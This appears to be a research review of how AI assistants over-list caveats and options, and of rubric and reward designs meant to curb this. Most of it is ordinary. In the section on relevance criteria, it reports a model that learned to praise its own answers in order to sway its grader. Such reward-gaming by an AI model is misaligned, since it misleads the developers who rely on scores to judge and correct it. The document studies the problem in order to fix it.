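Detailed messages can also prompt people to look for more detail. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) tested an AI aid for people who had to gather information before deciding. In a preliminary study, the aid made decisions more accurate but slower, and people searched for more information, especially when the aid gave exact details instead of the gist.

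In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), a study of students working with an AI tutor, each additional 100 words in the tutor's message was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student's next message showed understanding. That is the difference between a 50% chance and about a 44% chance. But the study didn't vary length experimentally, and harder problems may lead to both longer explanations and less understanding. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even after the analysis accounted for length, so what the extra words contain probably matters more than how many there are.

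Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KnowSim*, varied the completeness of answers. To validate a simulated user, they collected 705 conversations between people and AI assistants about competition mathematics or questions from professional fields. In two of the study's four parts, participants used three versions of the same model: one that gave complete explanations, one that adapted to what the person seemed to know, and one that mostly asked guiding questions. The study also compared participants' ratings with what they had learned.

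Feeling overloaded was a poor guide to whether an answer taught someone less, at least in these conversations. Across all 123 mathematics participants, the correlation between feeling overloaded and learning was only −0.05. Among the 47 most knowledgeable, it was −0.30, which is the direction we would expect if too much information prevents learning.

### A trial of chatbots for medical decisions

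The best-known experiment on decisions is a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues (2025), *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they liked.

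Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

During the conversations, the models suggested about 2.2 conditions on average, and about a third of these were right. Participants' final answers contained about 1.3 conditions, of which just under 40% were right, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

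The trial can't show that the number of suggestions caused the poor results. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a model or no model, but they didn't vary how many conditions the models suggested. Two suggestions is also not a long list. Participants often left out symptoms that the model needed, and many of the suggestions were wrong, which is a different fault from over-enumeration. A direct test would show people the same correct diagnosis alone, with two other possibilities, or with seven, and compare their decisions.

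The trial does show that mentioning the right item is not enough. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of its conversations, yet only about a third of its users' final answers included one. A coverage score would credit the model for every one of those mentions.

### How minor details weaken serious ones

Readers can notice the most important item and still give it too little weight. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) showed this in *The Dilution Effect* by asking people to predict how someone would behave. When participants knew only a fact that seemed informative, such as the person's university subject, they made fairly extreme predictions. Adding facts irrelevant to the behaviour made their predictions less extreme.

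Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* gives a similar example about a student called Tom. His study habits are relevant to how well he does, but details about his grandparents and his occasional games of pool make those habits seem less important.

Those details are irrelevant, whereas over-enumeration adds relevant ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) tests a closer case. American drug advertisements have to list frequent side effects as well as serious ones, so a warning about strokes can appear beside one about dry mouth. Sivanathan and Kakkar showed some people the full list and others only the serious side effects, then asked how severe the drug's side effects were overall.

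| Drug and format | Participants | Drop in judged severity with the full list |
|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio advertisement | 804 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, fact box | 399 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, text between two lists of benefits | 452 | 0.30 |

The drops are measured in standard deviations, which describe how much ratings vary between people. Pooling these experiments with two others gave an average drop of 0.285 standard deviations. At that size, about 61% of people who see only the serious side effects rate the drug's side effects as more severe than the average person who sees the full list. The effect is modest, but in the Cymbalta experiment, three extra seconds of audio naming three minor side effects were enough to produce a drop.

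Inattention doesn't explain the result. People who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement remembered more of the serious side effects than those who heard the shorter one (3.18 against 2.78). Sivanathan and Kakkar think that people average the items. If *sᵢ* is the severity of item *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight a person gives it, the judged severity is

$$S = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

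A minor item adds little to the top of this fraction but adds its full weight to the bottom. Another experiment tested this by printing the serious side effects in large, bold red type, which should increase their weight. People who saw this version judged the drug as severely as those who saw only the serious side effects, even though it still listed the minor ones.

An additive rubric scores the same list very differently. Suppose that in the head-injury example, the advice to go to an emergency department has an importance of 10, the three useful points have 6 each and the twelve easy mentions have 1 each. The four-item answer totals 28 and the sixteen-item answer totals 40, but their equally weighted averages are 7 and 2.5. Real readers are unlikely to average this mechanically, and the drug experiments found much smaller drops. But if readers average at all, each minor caveat can raise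 the answer's reward while making the situation seem less urgent to the person with the injury.

These results support only cautious conclusions about AI answers. Participants may have read "overall severity" as average severity, in which case their lower rating for the longer list was correct. In the Concerta experiment, participants also judged how safe the drug would be to take, which partly addresses this problem. Participants never had to choose whether to take a drug. Sivanathan and Kakkar write that the full list made drugs more attractive, but in three of the experiments they found only an indirect effect, in which people who judged the side effects less severe also liked the drug more.

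Psychologists also disagree about why dilution happens. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to people's assumption that whatever they are told is relevant, which is close to Grice's account of conversation. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that uninformative details change a prediction by making the person seem a better or worse example of their category, so details that make the person seem more typical can strengthen the prediction.

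These explanations have different implications for lists of caveats. If readers average the risks, a minor caveat weakens a serious one no matter who wrote the list. If dilution depends on readers assuming that everything listed is relevant, those who have learned that an assistant lists everything might discount the minor caveats, but they might also start to discount the serious ones. An experiment could compare how new and experienced users respond to real assistant answers, measuring whether they seek care rather than how severe they think the risks are.

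### Too many options

Research on lists of options is separate, and nearly all of it is about shopping. In *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in an upmarket grocery store with either six or 24 exotic jams. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the smaller one.

In another of their experiments, people chose from six or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 options found choosing more enjoyable, but also more difficult and frustrating. They were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked, rating it 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among those with six options. At the end, 12% of them took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of the six-option group.

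Later attempts to find the same effect often failed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. A repeat of the jam experiment in a German supermarket, with about twice as many participants, found no harm from the larger display.

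An average effect of zero can hide real effects in both directions, and the results varied more between studies than chance would explain. People who knew the products well or already had clear preferences did better with more options. A later meta-analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015), found a significant effect of the number of options after accounting for the conditions that make overload more or less likely. The two analyses disagree about the overall effect, but both are consistent with long lists helping some people and hindering others.

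Who the reader is therefore matters more than any fixed limit on options. A nurse comparing wound dressings may want ten, while someone buying a first dressing for a blister probably wants one recommendation. People often ask an assistant because they don't know the subject, which is when overload is most plausible. But an assistant can say which option is best, and overload is unlikely when one option is clearly better than the rest. Assistants also seldom offer close to 24 choices. The large sets in the 2010 analysis averaged 34 options and the small ones seven, so a typical assistant's list would count as small in most of these experiments.

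### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured readers' confidence in AI answers. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice or trivia questions. The models gave their answers first and wrote explanations afterwards, so a longer explanation could not make an answer more accurate. Participants read an explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

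The experiments on length had 179 participants, each of whom judged 40 answers. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. The researchers also varied how confident the explanations sounded and spread the kinds evenly across the questions.

Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently as if they had the same effect. For short explanations compared with none, the ratio was over 100.

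The extra text didn't help people spot wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured the probability that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Confidence mattered in practice, because participants who answered the multiple-choice questions themselves agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right only about half the time.

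This is good evidence that length can create misplaced confidence, but it is less direct about over-enumeration, because the longer versions contained more reasoning in support of an answer. A list of extra facts or caveats might not have the same effect. Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations expressing doubt lowered confidence, and caveats might do the same.

A newer study, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), tested how personal context and a warm tone change people's trust in an assistant. Among roughly 400 participants, the average length of the assistant's answers did not predict how far their confidence shifted. But the study did not vary length separately, and adding context lengthened answers by only 21 words. That difference may be too small to matter, so the result does not rule out an effect of much longer answers.

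### When readers prefer more

Readers often prefer fuller answers, as raters did in OpenAI's summary experiments. They may have good reasons, such as curiosity about the background or a need for enough detail to check the answer.

But people can give high ratings to a conversation that taught them little. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics conversations, people who rated the assistant more highly tended to learn less, with a correlation of −0.27 between rated quality and improvement on a test. The correlation was also negative among novices and intermediate participants, so it wasn't just due to experts having little left to learn. Lee and colleagues did not show that fuller answers caused the high ratings, but the finding is still a warning for developers who train on ratings.

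People don't always prefer an immediate, complete answer either. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, ran four studies in which 163 people discussed their own health questions with AI systems. Participants valued being asked questions about their circumstances, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a randomized, blinded comparison, they rated an assistant that asked such questions as more helpful, relevant and tailored than an ordinary one. These ratings don't show that people made better health decisions.

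Experts and people making plans have more reason to want broad answers. Lee and colleagues give the example of a doctor and a patient who both ask how to tell that a lymphoma has become more aggressive. The doctor can quickly use a dense answer about symptoms and scans that would overwhelm the patient. Someone planning to buy a house also needs to hear about problems they did not think to ask about.

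### The cost of leaving out a warning

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested how an assistant applies a preference for short answers to questions that involve a hidden risk. The test has 100 everyday decisions. In one, someone with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, without mentioning carbon monoxide. Each scenario has one list of critical items, which protect the user or could change the decision, and another of accurate items that are safe to leave out.

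The assistant's memory contained facts about the user, such as the attached garage. In one version it also contained the line "Prefers short, simple answers". The table shows how often an answer left out at least one critical item.

| Model | Without the preference | With the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
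| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |

With the preference in memory, 78% to 96% of the answers with a gap gave no sign that anything was missing. Omissions are therefore harder for readers to deal with than surplus items. A reader can skip an unnecessary sentence about storing eggs, but can't notice that a sentence about carbon monoxide is missing unless they already know the danger.

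No people made decisions in this experiment, so it measures what models leave out, not the harm that follows. The scenarios also contain hidden risks by design, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary questions. Short answers can still include the warning. Gemini's 23-word answer advised keeping the generator at a distance, even with the preference in memory.

Under the earlier rule, an item should be included if its probability of being needed, multiplied by its value, exceeds the burden it puts on the reader. A warning about carbon monoxide passes easily, because it takes seconds to read and may save a life. Dilution makes it harder for minor items to pass, because they may weaken a serious warning nearby.

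Suppose a minor caveat is worth 1 to one reader in twenty, so its average value is 0.05. The same answer contains a serious warning worth 100 to anyone who follows it. If adding the caveat leads one reader in a thousand to ignore the warning, the average loss is 0.1, twice what the caveat is worth. An experiment would need tens of thousands of readers to detect a change that small, so the drug studies can't show whether it happens. The loss from leaving out the serious warning would be far larger, up to 100 for every reader who would have followed it.

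## Trials of remedies: relevance criteria, changing rubrics and clarifying questions

A remedy for over-enumeration has to remove points the user doesn't need, like the sentence about egg allergies, and keep the ones they do, like the sentence about carbon monoxide. Both sentences are true, on topic and short, so a length limit can't separate them. Developers have tried changing the grading criteria, changing how points are combined into a score, and training the assistant to ask clarifying questions before it answers.

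### Criteria that ask for relevance

The simplest remedy is to tell the grader to reward relevance. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists the criteria that a critic model used to grade K2's answers in training. Under one criterion, clarity and relevance, an answer should be succinct, fully address what the user wants and leave out unnecessary detail. It should preferably use brief paragraphs or compact lists, and "long itemizations should be avoided" unless the task requires them. When the user expects a choice, the answer should commit to one.

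The rule against long itemizations is easy to check, but it covers only format. A model could satisfy it by writing the seven surplus facts about eggs as a paragraph. The critic would then have to identify them as "unnecessary detail", and the criterion includes no guidance on how to recognise that.

Moonshot acknowledges that its criteria may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion, because they discourage hedging and reward a single decisive answer. Asked "How do I reset my watch?", a model trained on these criteria could guess at one reading instead of listing three, and be right a third of the time. A separate criterion does allow follow-up questions, if the model uses them judiciously.

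K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard of users' votes in July 2025, but that ranking can't show how much this criterion contributed. Moonshot also penalized answers that exceeded a token budget set for each type of task, so even if K2's answers were found to be focused, either the criterion or the penalty could be the cause.

Other sets of criteria require both concision and thoroughness. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) includes a set of general criteria, one of which is to "keep each sentence carrying new information". All eight sentences of the long egg answer meet it, since each adds a fact. The next criterion is to cover all the major aspects that the prompt implies, including edge cases, a term that fairly describes the altitude and allergy warnings. Gunjal and colleagues instructed their rubric-writing model to include conciseness as a criterion only "if brevity is valued".

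A model can also learn to claim that its answer is relevant. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes an earlier training experiment in which the model began to praise its own answers, with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and often persuaded the grader. One of Moonshot's rules forbids any sentence explaining why the answer is good, which blocks this trick but not the next one.

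### Turning relevance into a checkable test

Graders work best with clear yes-or-no criteria, which pushes rubric writers towards measuring length. The instructions for writing synthetic rubrics in *Online Rubrics Elicitation* reject "Response is too verbose" as too subjective and suggest "Response is less than 500 words long" instead. The word limit is easier to check, but it doesn't measure whether the reader needed the words.

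A better test is whether removing the item from the answer would change what this reader does. The next table applies this test to the rubric for the egg question. The grader takes off a point for each added item that fails.

| Criterion | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct time for a hard yolk | 5 | 8 |
| Mentions altitude | 2 | 0 |
| Mentions storage | 2 | 0 |
| Contains no false statement | 1 | 2 |
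| Each added item that would not change how this cook boils the egg | 0 | −1 |

The altitude sentence passes the test for a cook in La Paz but not for most others. The rubric's writer doesn't know where the cook lives, so the revised rubric neither adds nor deducts points for that sentence. It deducts one point for each of the other six added sentences.

| Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
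| The time alone | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| The time and the altitude warning | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| All eight sentences | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| The seven added sentences without the time | 0.5 | 0 |

The test suits questions that lead to an action. Someone who asks who Vlad the Impaler was may not plan to act on the answer, so the grader would have to check instead whether the response answers the question less well without the item. Reasons are also hard to judge with this test. A sentence explaining why a head injury needs a hospital visit doesn't change what the reader is told to do, but it may persuade them to go.

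The test also needs a grader that can predict what a reader needs, and current graders are not very good at this. *Eat Your Precision* compared five candidate training graders with the majority verdict of three leading models. The grader it chose correlated with that verdict at 0.70 on whether a sentence was correct, but at only 0.53 on whether it was necessary. No candidate exceeded 0.58 on necessity.

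Its researchers therefore replaced the direct question with a calculation. Each criterion in the rubric carries one credit, split equally among the sentences that help meet it. If four sentences recommend the same antihistamines, each gets a quarter of that credit, while a sentence that meets two criteria by itself gets two credits. The grader then sets a threshold for the answer, and sentences that score below it count as unnecessary.

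The researchers tested the method by removing sentences from 40 answers, starting with those it had marked unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. When they instead removed sentences that the grader had directly judged unnecessary, coverage fell steadily from the start. The method also worked better as a training reward. The resulting model's medical answers beat the starting model's in 68% of comparisons, against 44% when the reward was the grader's direct judgment of necessity.

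However, this removal test measures whether removing material would change the rubric score, not whether it would change what the reader does. When asked the earlier question about allergies and coughing, the model trained with this reward still explained three ways that allergies cause coughs and described five classes of medicine. If the rubric's writer expects all of that, the test won't count any of it as surplus.

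The revised egg rubric is also shorter than the original, which may help. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on instruction-following prompts with expert-written rubrics that averaged 7.4 criteria, compared with more than 30 for RubricHub's medical prompts. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while answers became 33% shorter, from 1,097 tokens to 733. So rubric training doesn't always produce longer answers. But the experiment was small, and the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep. The prompts may also have included instructions to be brief.

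### Negative criteria and unequal penalties

Negative criteria deduct points for specific faults. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which grades coding agents, gives sensible rules for writing them. Each should describe harmful behaviour that a grader can observe, not merely the absence of a good quality. By that standard, a rubric for medical answers could include "recommends a medicine it has already recommended" as a negative criterion, but not "lacks focus".

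Some developers write a set of negative criteria once and reuse it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, describe an earlier method, RIFL, that adds a fixed set of these criteria for known faults. Moonshot's bans on opening compliments and self-justification work similarly. Reusing a list takes little work, and it suits faults that look the same in every answer, such as "Great question!"

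Surplus items differ from answer to answer, so they are hard to list as faults in advance. *Online Rubrics Elicitation* gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for saying that the gas turns limewater milky. One answer says this and adds that calcium carbonate, the substance that makes the limewater milky, is slightly soluble in acidic conditions. The addition is accurate but unnecessary, and the answer still gets full marks.

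A general ban avoids that problem. The ban in *Eat Your Precision* requires that "every part is needed, with nothing repeated, padded, tangential". Adding this criterion and a similar one for accuracy made little difference on RubricHub's medical prompts but raised wins on HealthBench from 7.1% to 18.5%. However, the model trained with these criteria avoided fewer of the specific faults named in its rubrics. It met 34.0% of absence-based criteria, compared with 37.2% under the standard reward and 40.4% before training.

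Penalties can also differ in size. In WHBench, the women's health test by Maurya and colleagues, an answer earns 5 points if it includes everything that safety requires and loses 4 if it doesn't, a difference of 9. Following the formatting instructions makes a difference of only 3, so good formatting can't easily make up for omitting a vital warning. But none of the 23 criteria penalizes unneeded material, so the safest way to score well is to include every warning that might apply.

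Suppose a developer corrects this by taking away *s* points for each surplus item, while omitting a needed one costs *o* points. If an item has probability *p* of being needed, a model that maximizes its score should include it when

$$p > \frac{s}{s+o}$$

With *o* at 9 and *s* at 1, the threshold is 10%. That would remove most asides about eggs, but it would also remove a safety warning that one reader in twenty needs. To keep a warning that matters to one reader in a thousand, a developer would have to set the penalty for omitting it at 999 times the penalty for a surplus item. The penalty for each omission should therefore depend on the harm it could do, and a single rate will be wrong for most omissions.

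### Rubrics that change during training

If nobody can list the faults in advance, a developer can look for them as they appear, as *Online Rubrics Elicitation* does at each training step. For each prompt, it pairs eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. A language model looks for differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new criteria with positive weights. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric before calculating the reward.

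One of the new criteria, "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration," almost defines the remedy. Another gives 5 points for listing only the directly relevant ways a protein protects neurons. Criteria against gaming the rubric, including the one on over-enumeration, made up 7.7% of the changes the researchers classified.

Many of the other new criteria reward more content. In one published example, a user has the chemical glyoxal and wants an economical way to make a particular compound from it, with the hazards identified. The method added 13 criteria worth a total of 43 points. A criterion for a concise and focused answer is worth 3 points, while criteria for further material, including reaction monitoring, purification, an alternative route, cost analysis and advice on scaling up, are worth 21 in total. A model trained on this rubric would gain more by adding sections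 than by cutting them.

The measured gains reflect this mixture. The table shows scores for the same seven-billion-parameter model after different kinds of training. In the last two rows, the method compared the current model's answers with those of the model named in brackets.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
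| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same, with fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Changing rubrics (previous step) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |
| Changing rubrics (starting model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |

Fixed rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval score by 16 points but did not change the length-controlled score, so the judge seems to have rewarded longer answers. Changing the rubrics added about eight more points to the ordinary score and about three to the length-controlled one. Some of the improvement remains after correcting for length, but a fixed list of general criteria achieved most of it without any updating. The length-controlled score also doesn't measure whether the improved answers contained fewer unnecessary items.

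*Eat Your Precision* later tested changing rubrics alongside several other remedies, using medical prompts and the same starting model. It counted a win when GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Coverage | Sentences necessary and correct | Characters | Wins, RubricHub | Wins, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
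| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Changing rubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Coverage and per-sentence precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

Training with changing rubrics produced the highest coverage in the table, but its answers still lost about nine in ten comparisons on RubricHub. The rewards that worked either scored the answer as a whole or penalized each unneeded sentence. Scoring the whole answer lost more than half of the coverage gained in training. Win rates this low may partly reflect the judge's instructions, as the earlier comparison with a different judge prompt showed, but the lengths of the answers do not depend on the judge.

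Newer systems limit how far a changing rubric can grow. In *AMARIS* (2026), the instructions for each update are to keep the criteria as few as possible, leave a core group unchanged and cap the total available reward at 5 points. Under a cap, a new criterion has to take its points from others, so adding criteria can't keep raising the reward for longer answers. The update also records lessons from earlier failures, such as a criterion for wit that encouraged sarcasm.

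*DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to a research assistant that searches the web. According to *Eat Your Precision*, these rubrics add criteria for useful content found during the searches and for undesirable behaviour in the model's answers. Adding criteria for useful content makes sense for research reports, whose readers usually want breadth. For a narrow question, it could mean that the answer is expected to include each newly found fact.

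### Withholding credit and dropping criteria

Two other remedies leave the criteria alone and change the scoring. One is the reduced credit for unmet dependencies in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. In the head-injury example, telling hospital staff about blood thinners is useful only to someone who goes to hospital. Suppose the grader thinks there is a 10% chance that the answer tells the person to go. Under the study's setting for a strong dependency, the advice about blood thinners keeps full credit in that 10% of cases and a fifth of its credit in the rest, so it earns

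$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

of its usual points.

People compared 250 pairs of answers from models trained with and without this change. Excluding ties, they preferred the answers from models trained with it 73% of the time, but they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric, not how much of the information they needed. The study also tested a simpler remedy: writing each dependency into the criterion itself and still adding up points. With Qwen2.5-7B, this achieved more than half of the gain in average score over three tests, so developers can get much of the benefit by rewording their rubrics.

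Discounting stops a model from earning points for the details when its answer misses the decision. Once the answer includes the decision, however, the twelve easy mentions earn full credit again. Grouped scoring has the same limit. Discounting also cannot supply a criterion that the rubric's writer left out.

Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all the answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. This is meant to make the model less likely to learn a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion, because the phrase is rewarded only some of the time.

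A stronger judge then graded the models on tests they had not trained on. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter model.

| Test and training | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench Hard, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

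Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping training near the peak, around step 200, would have avoided most of that loss under either method. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, because a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion could otherwise keep rewarding the same behaviour.

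These scores come from rubrics, so they don't show whether the answers contained less surplus, and the mathematics gives some reason for doubt. As Yang and colleagues show, dropout leaves an answer's average advantage over the others unchanged apart from a common scale, which the training algorithm removes. What it adds is noise, and the noise is largest for answers whose advantage rests on one criterion. If the advantage comes equally from *k* criteria and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the noise relative to the average is

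$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

An answer that is ahead because of one sound decision has relative noise of 100%, compared with 25% for an answer that is ahead because of sixteen mentions. Dropout may therefore discourage reliance on a single trick while barely reducing the incentive to cover many criteria.

### Asking instead of listing

All these methods score an answer as soon as the assistant gives it, so a clarifying question gets no credit. Zhang, Knox and Choi, who pointed out this problem with preference labels, proposed simulating replies from users who meant different things, having the assistant answer each of them, and ranking the assistant's possible first messages by how good the final answers are.

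The method scores those answers with an F-measure, which penalizes a list for its extra answers. The question about resetting a watch has three readings. A list covering all three contains the answer a given user wants, so its recall is 1, but its precision is 1/3 and its F-measure is 0.5. A clarifying question followed by the right answer scores 1. If the method measured only recall, listing and asking would score the same. In tests on ambiguous factual questions, training this way improved the F-measure by about 5% over training on ordinary preference labels.

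*CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, extended the idea to longer tasks, such as writing a document together. A simulated user continues the conversation for several more turns, and the reward for the current message depends on how those simulated conversations turn out. The reward combines the quality of the finished work with how well the assistant interacted, minus a penalty for the tokens used. In a trial with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. This is better evidence than most remedies have, because it comes from real users.

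Neither result isolates over-enumeration. The time saved in the trial could have come from better drafts, fewer corrections or less to read. Simulated users are patient and know what they meant, while a real person may ignore the question, misunderstand it or leave. A model trained on cooperative replies could also learn to ask too often, such as asking a cook which yolk they want when they have already said hard.

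### What developers' behaviour documents ask for

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes in general terms how they should behave. It lists "adding needless caveats" among the familiar failures of over-caution, along with refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms and lecturing people who did not ask. This works like a fixed negative criterion, but the model still has to decide which caveats are needless.

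OpenAI's older rule for hedges came closer to a test, since it depended on whether the uncertainty should change what the user does. When the company reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026, it dropped much of the detailed style guidance and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation. A model that follows the cook's intent would leave out the green ring without a rule about it. But this principle is harder to check than the old rule, and a grader could reasonably argue that a thorough answer serves the cook's intent as well.

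Outsiders cannot easily establish how either document affects over-enumeration, because companies change much else between releases. A fair test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the passage on caveats, and compare how many unneeded items appear in the answers.

### Could pruning remove a vital warning?

The strongest reason for leaving long answers alone is that any rule against surplus will sometimes remove something important. The remembered preference for short answers did this in Cahyono's experiment. But that preference concerned length, and a relevance criterion should distinguish a carbon monoxide warning from a remark about a generator's colour.

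Long answers are not reliably safe either. Maurya and colleagues counted how often an answer contained unsafe advice or left out something that safety required. This happened in 12.8% of answers from Claude Opus 4.6, 47.5% from GPT-5.4 and 90.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, although typical model answers were two to five times as long as the clinicians'. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on a strict language model judge, but the differences suggest that safety depends more on identifying the important warning than on length.

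The medical experiments in *Eat Your Precision* are also somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.4 rated the safety of the answers on a scale of 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Model | Safety | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.46 | 4.83 |
| Standard coverage reward | 4.98 | 5.34 |
| Two general criteria added | 5.11 | 5.64 |
| Changing rubrics | 5.39 | 5.68 |
| Coverage and per-sentence precision | 6.06 | 5.73 |

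The model penalized for unneeded sentences wrote the shortest answers of the trained models and had the highest ratings for both safety and completeness. Its answer about the allergic cough still ended by telling the reader to seek care for breathlessness, fever or blood in the phlegm. However, the ratings are a language model's overall impressions, which could miss a rare but fatal omission.

The precision reward can also discourage useful warnings that the rubric's writer forgot. Suppose the rubric for the head injury omits blood thinners. A sentence about them wouldn't affect the score under a coverage reward, so a model might still include it. The precision reward would lower the score because the sentence matches no criterion and so counts as unnecessary. An omission from the rubric can therefore do more harm when the reward penalizes unnecessary content more strictly.

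Developers can reduce this risk by exempting warnings from the penalty when omitting them could cause serious injury or loss, even if the rubric does not list them. The exemption has to stay narrow, or the model will present every caveat as a safety matter and dilute the important warnings, as happened with drug advertisements. Developers can also test for the two faults separately. They can count missing warnings on questions with a hidden danger, such as the one about the generator in the attached garage, and count surplus items on plain questions, such as the one about the egg. If the two scores were averaged, a model that lists everything could offset its surplus items with its high score on warnings.
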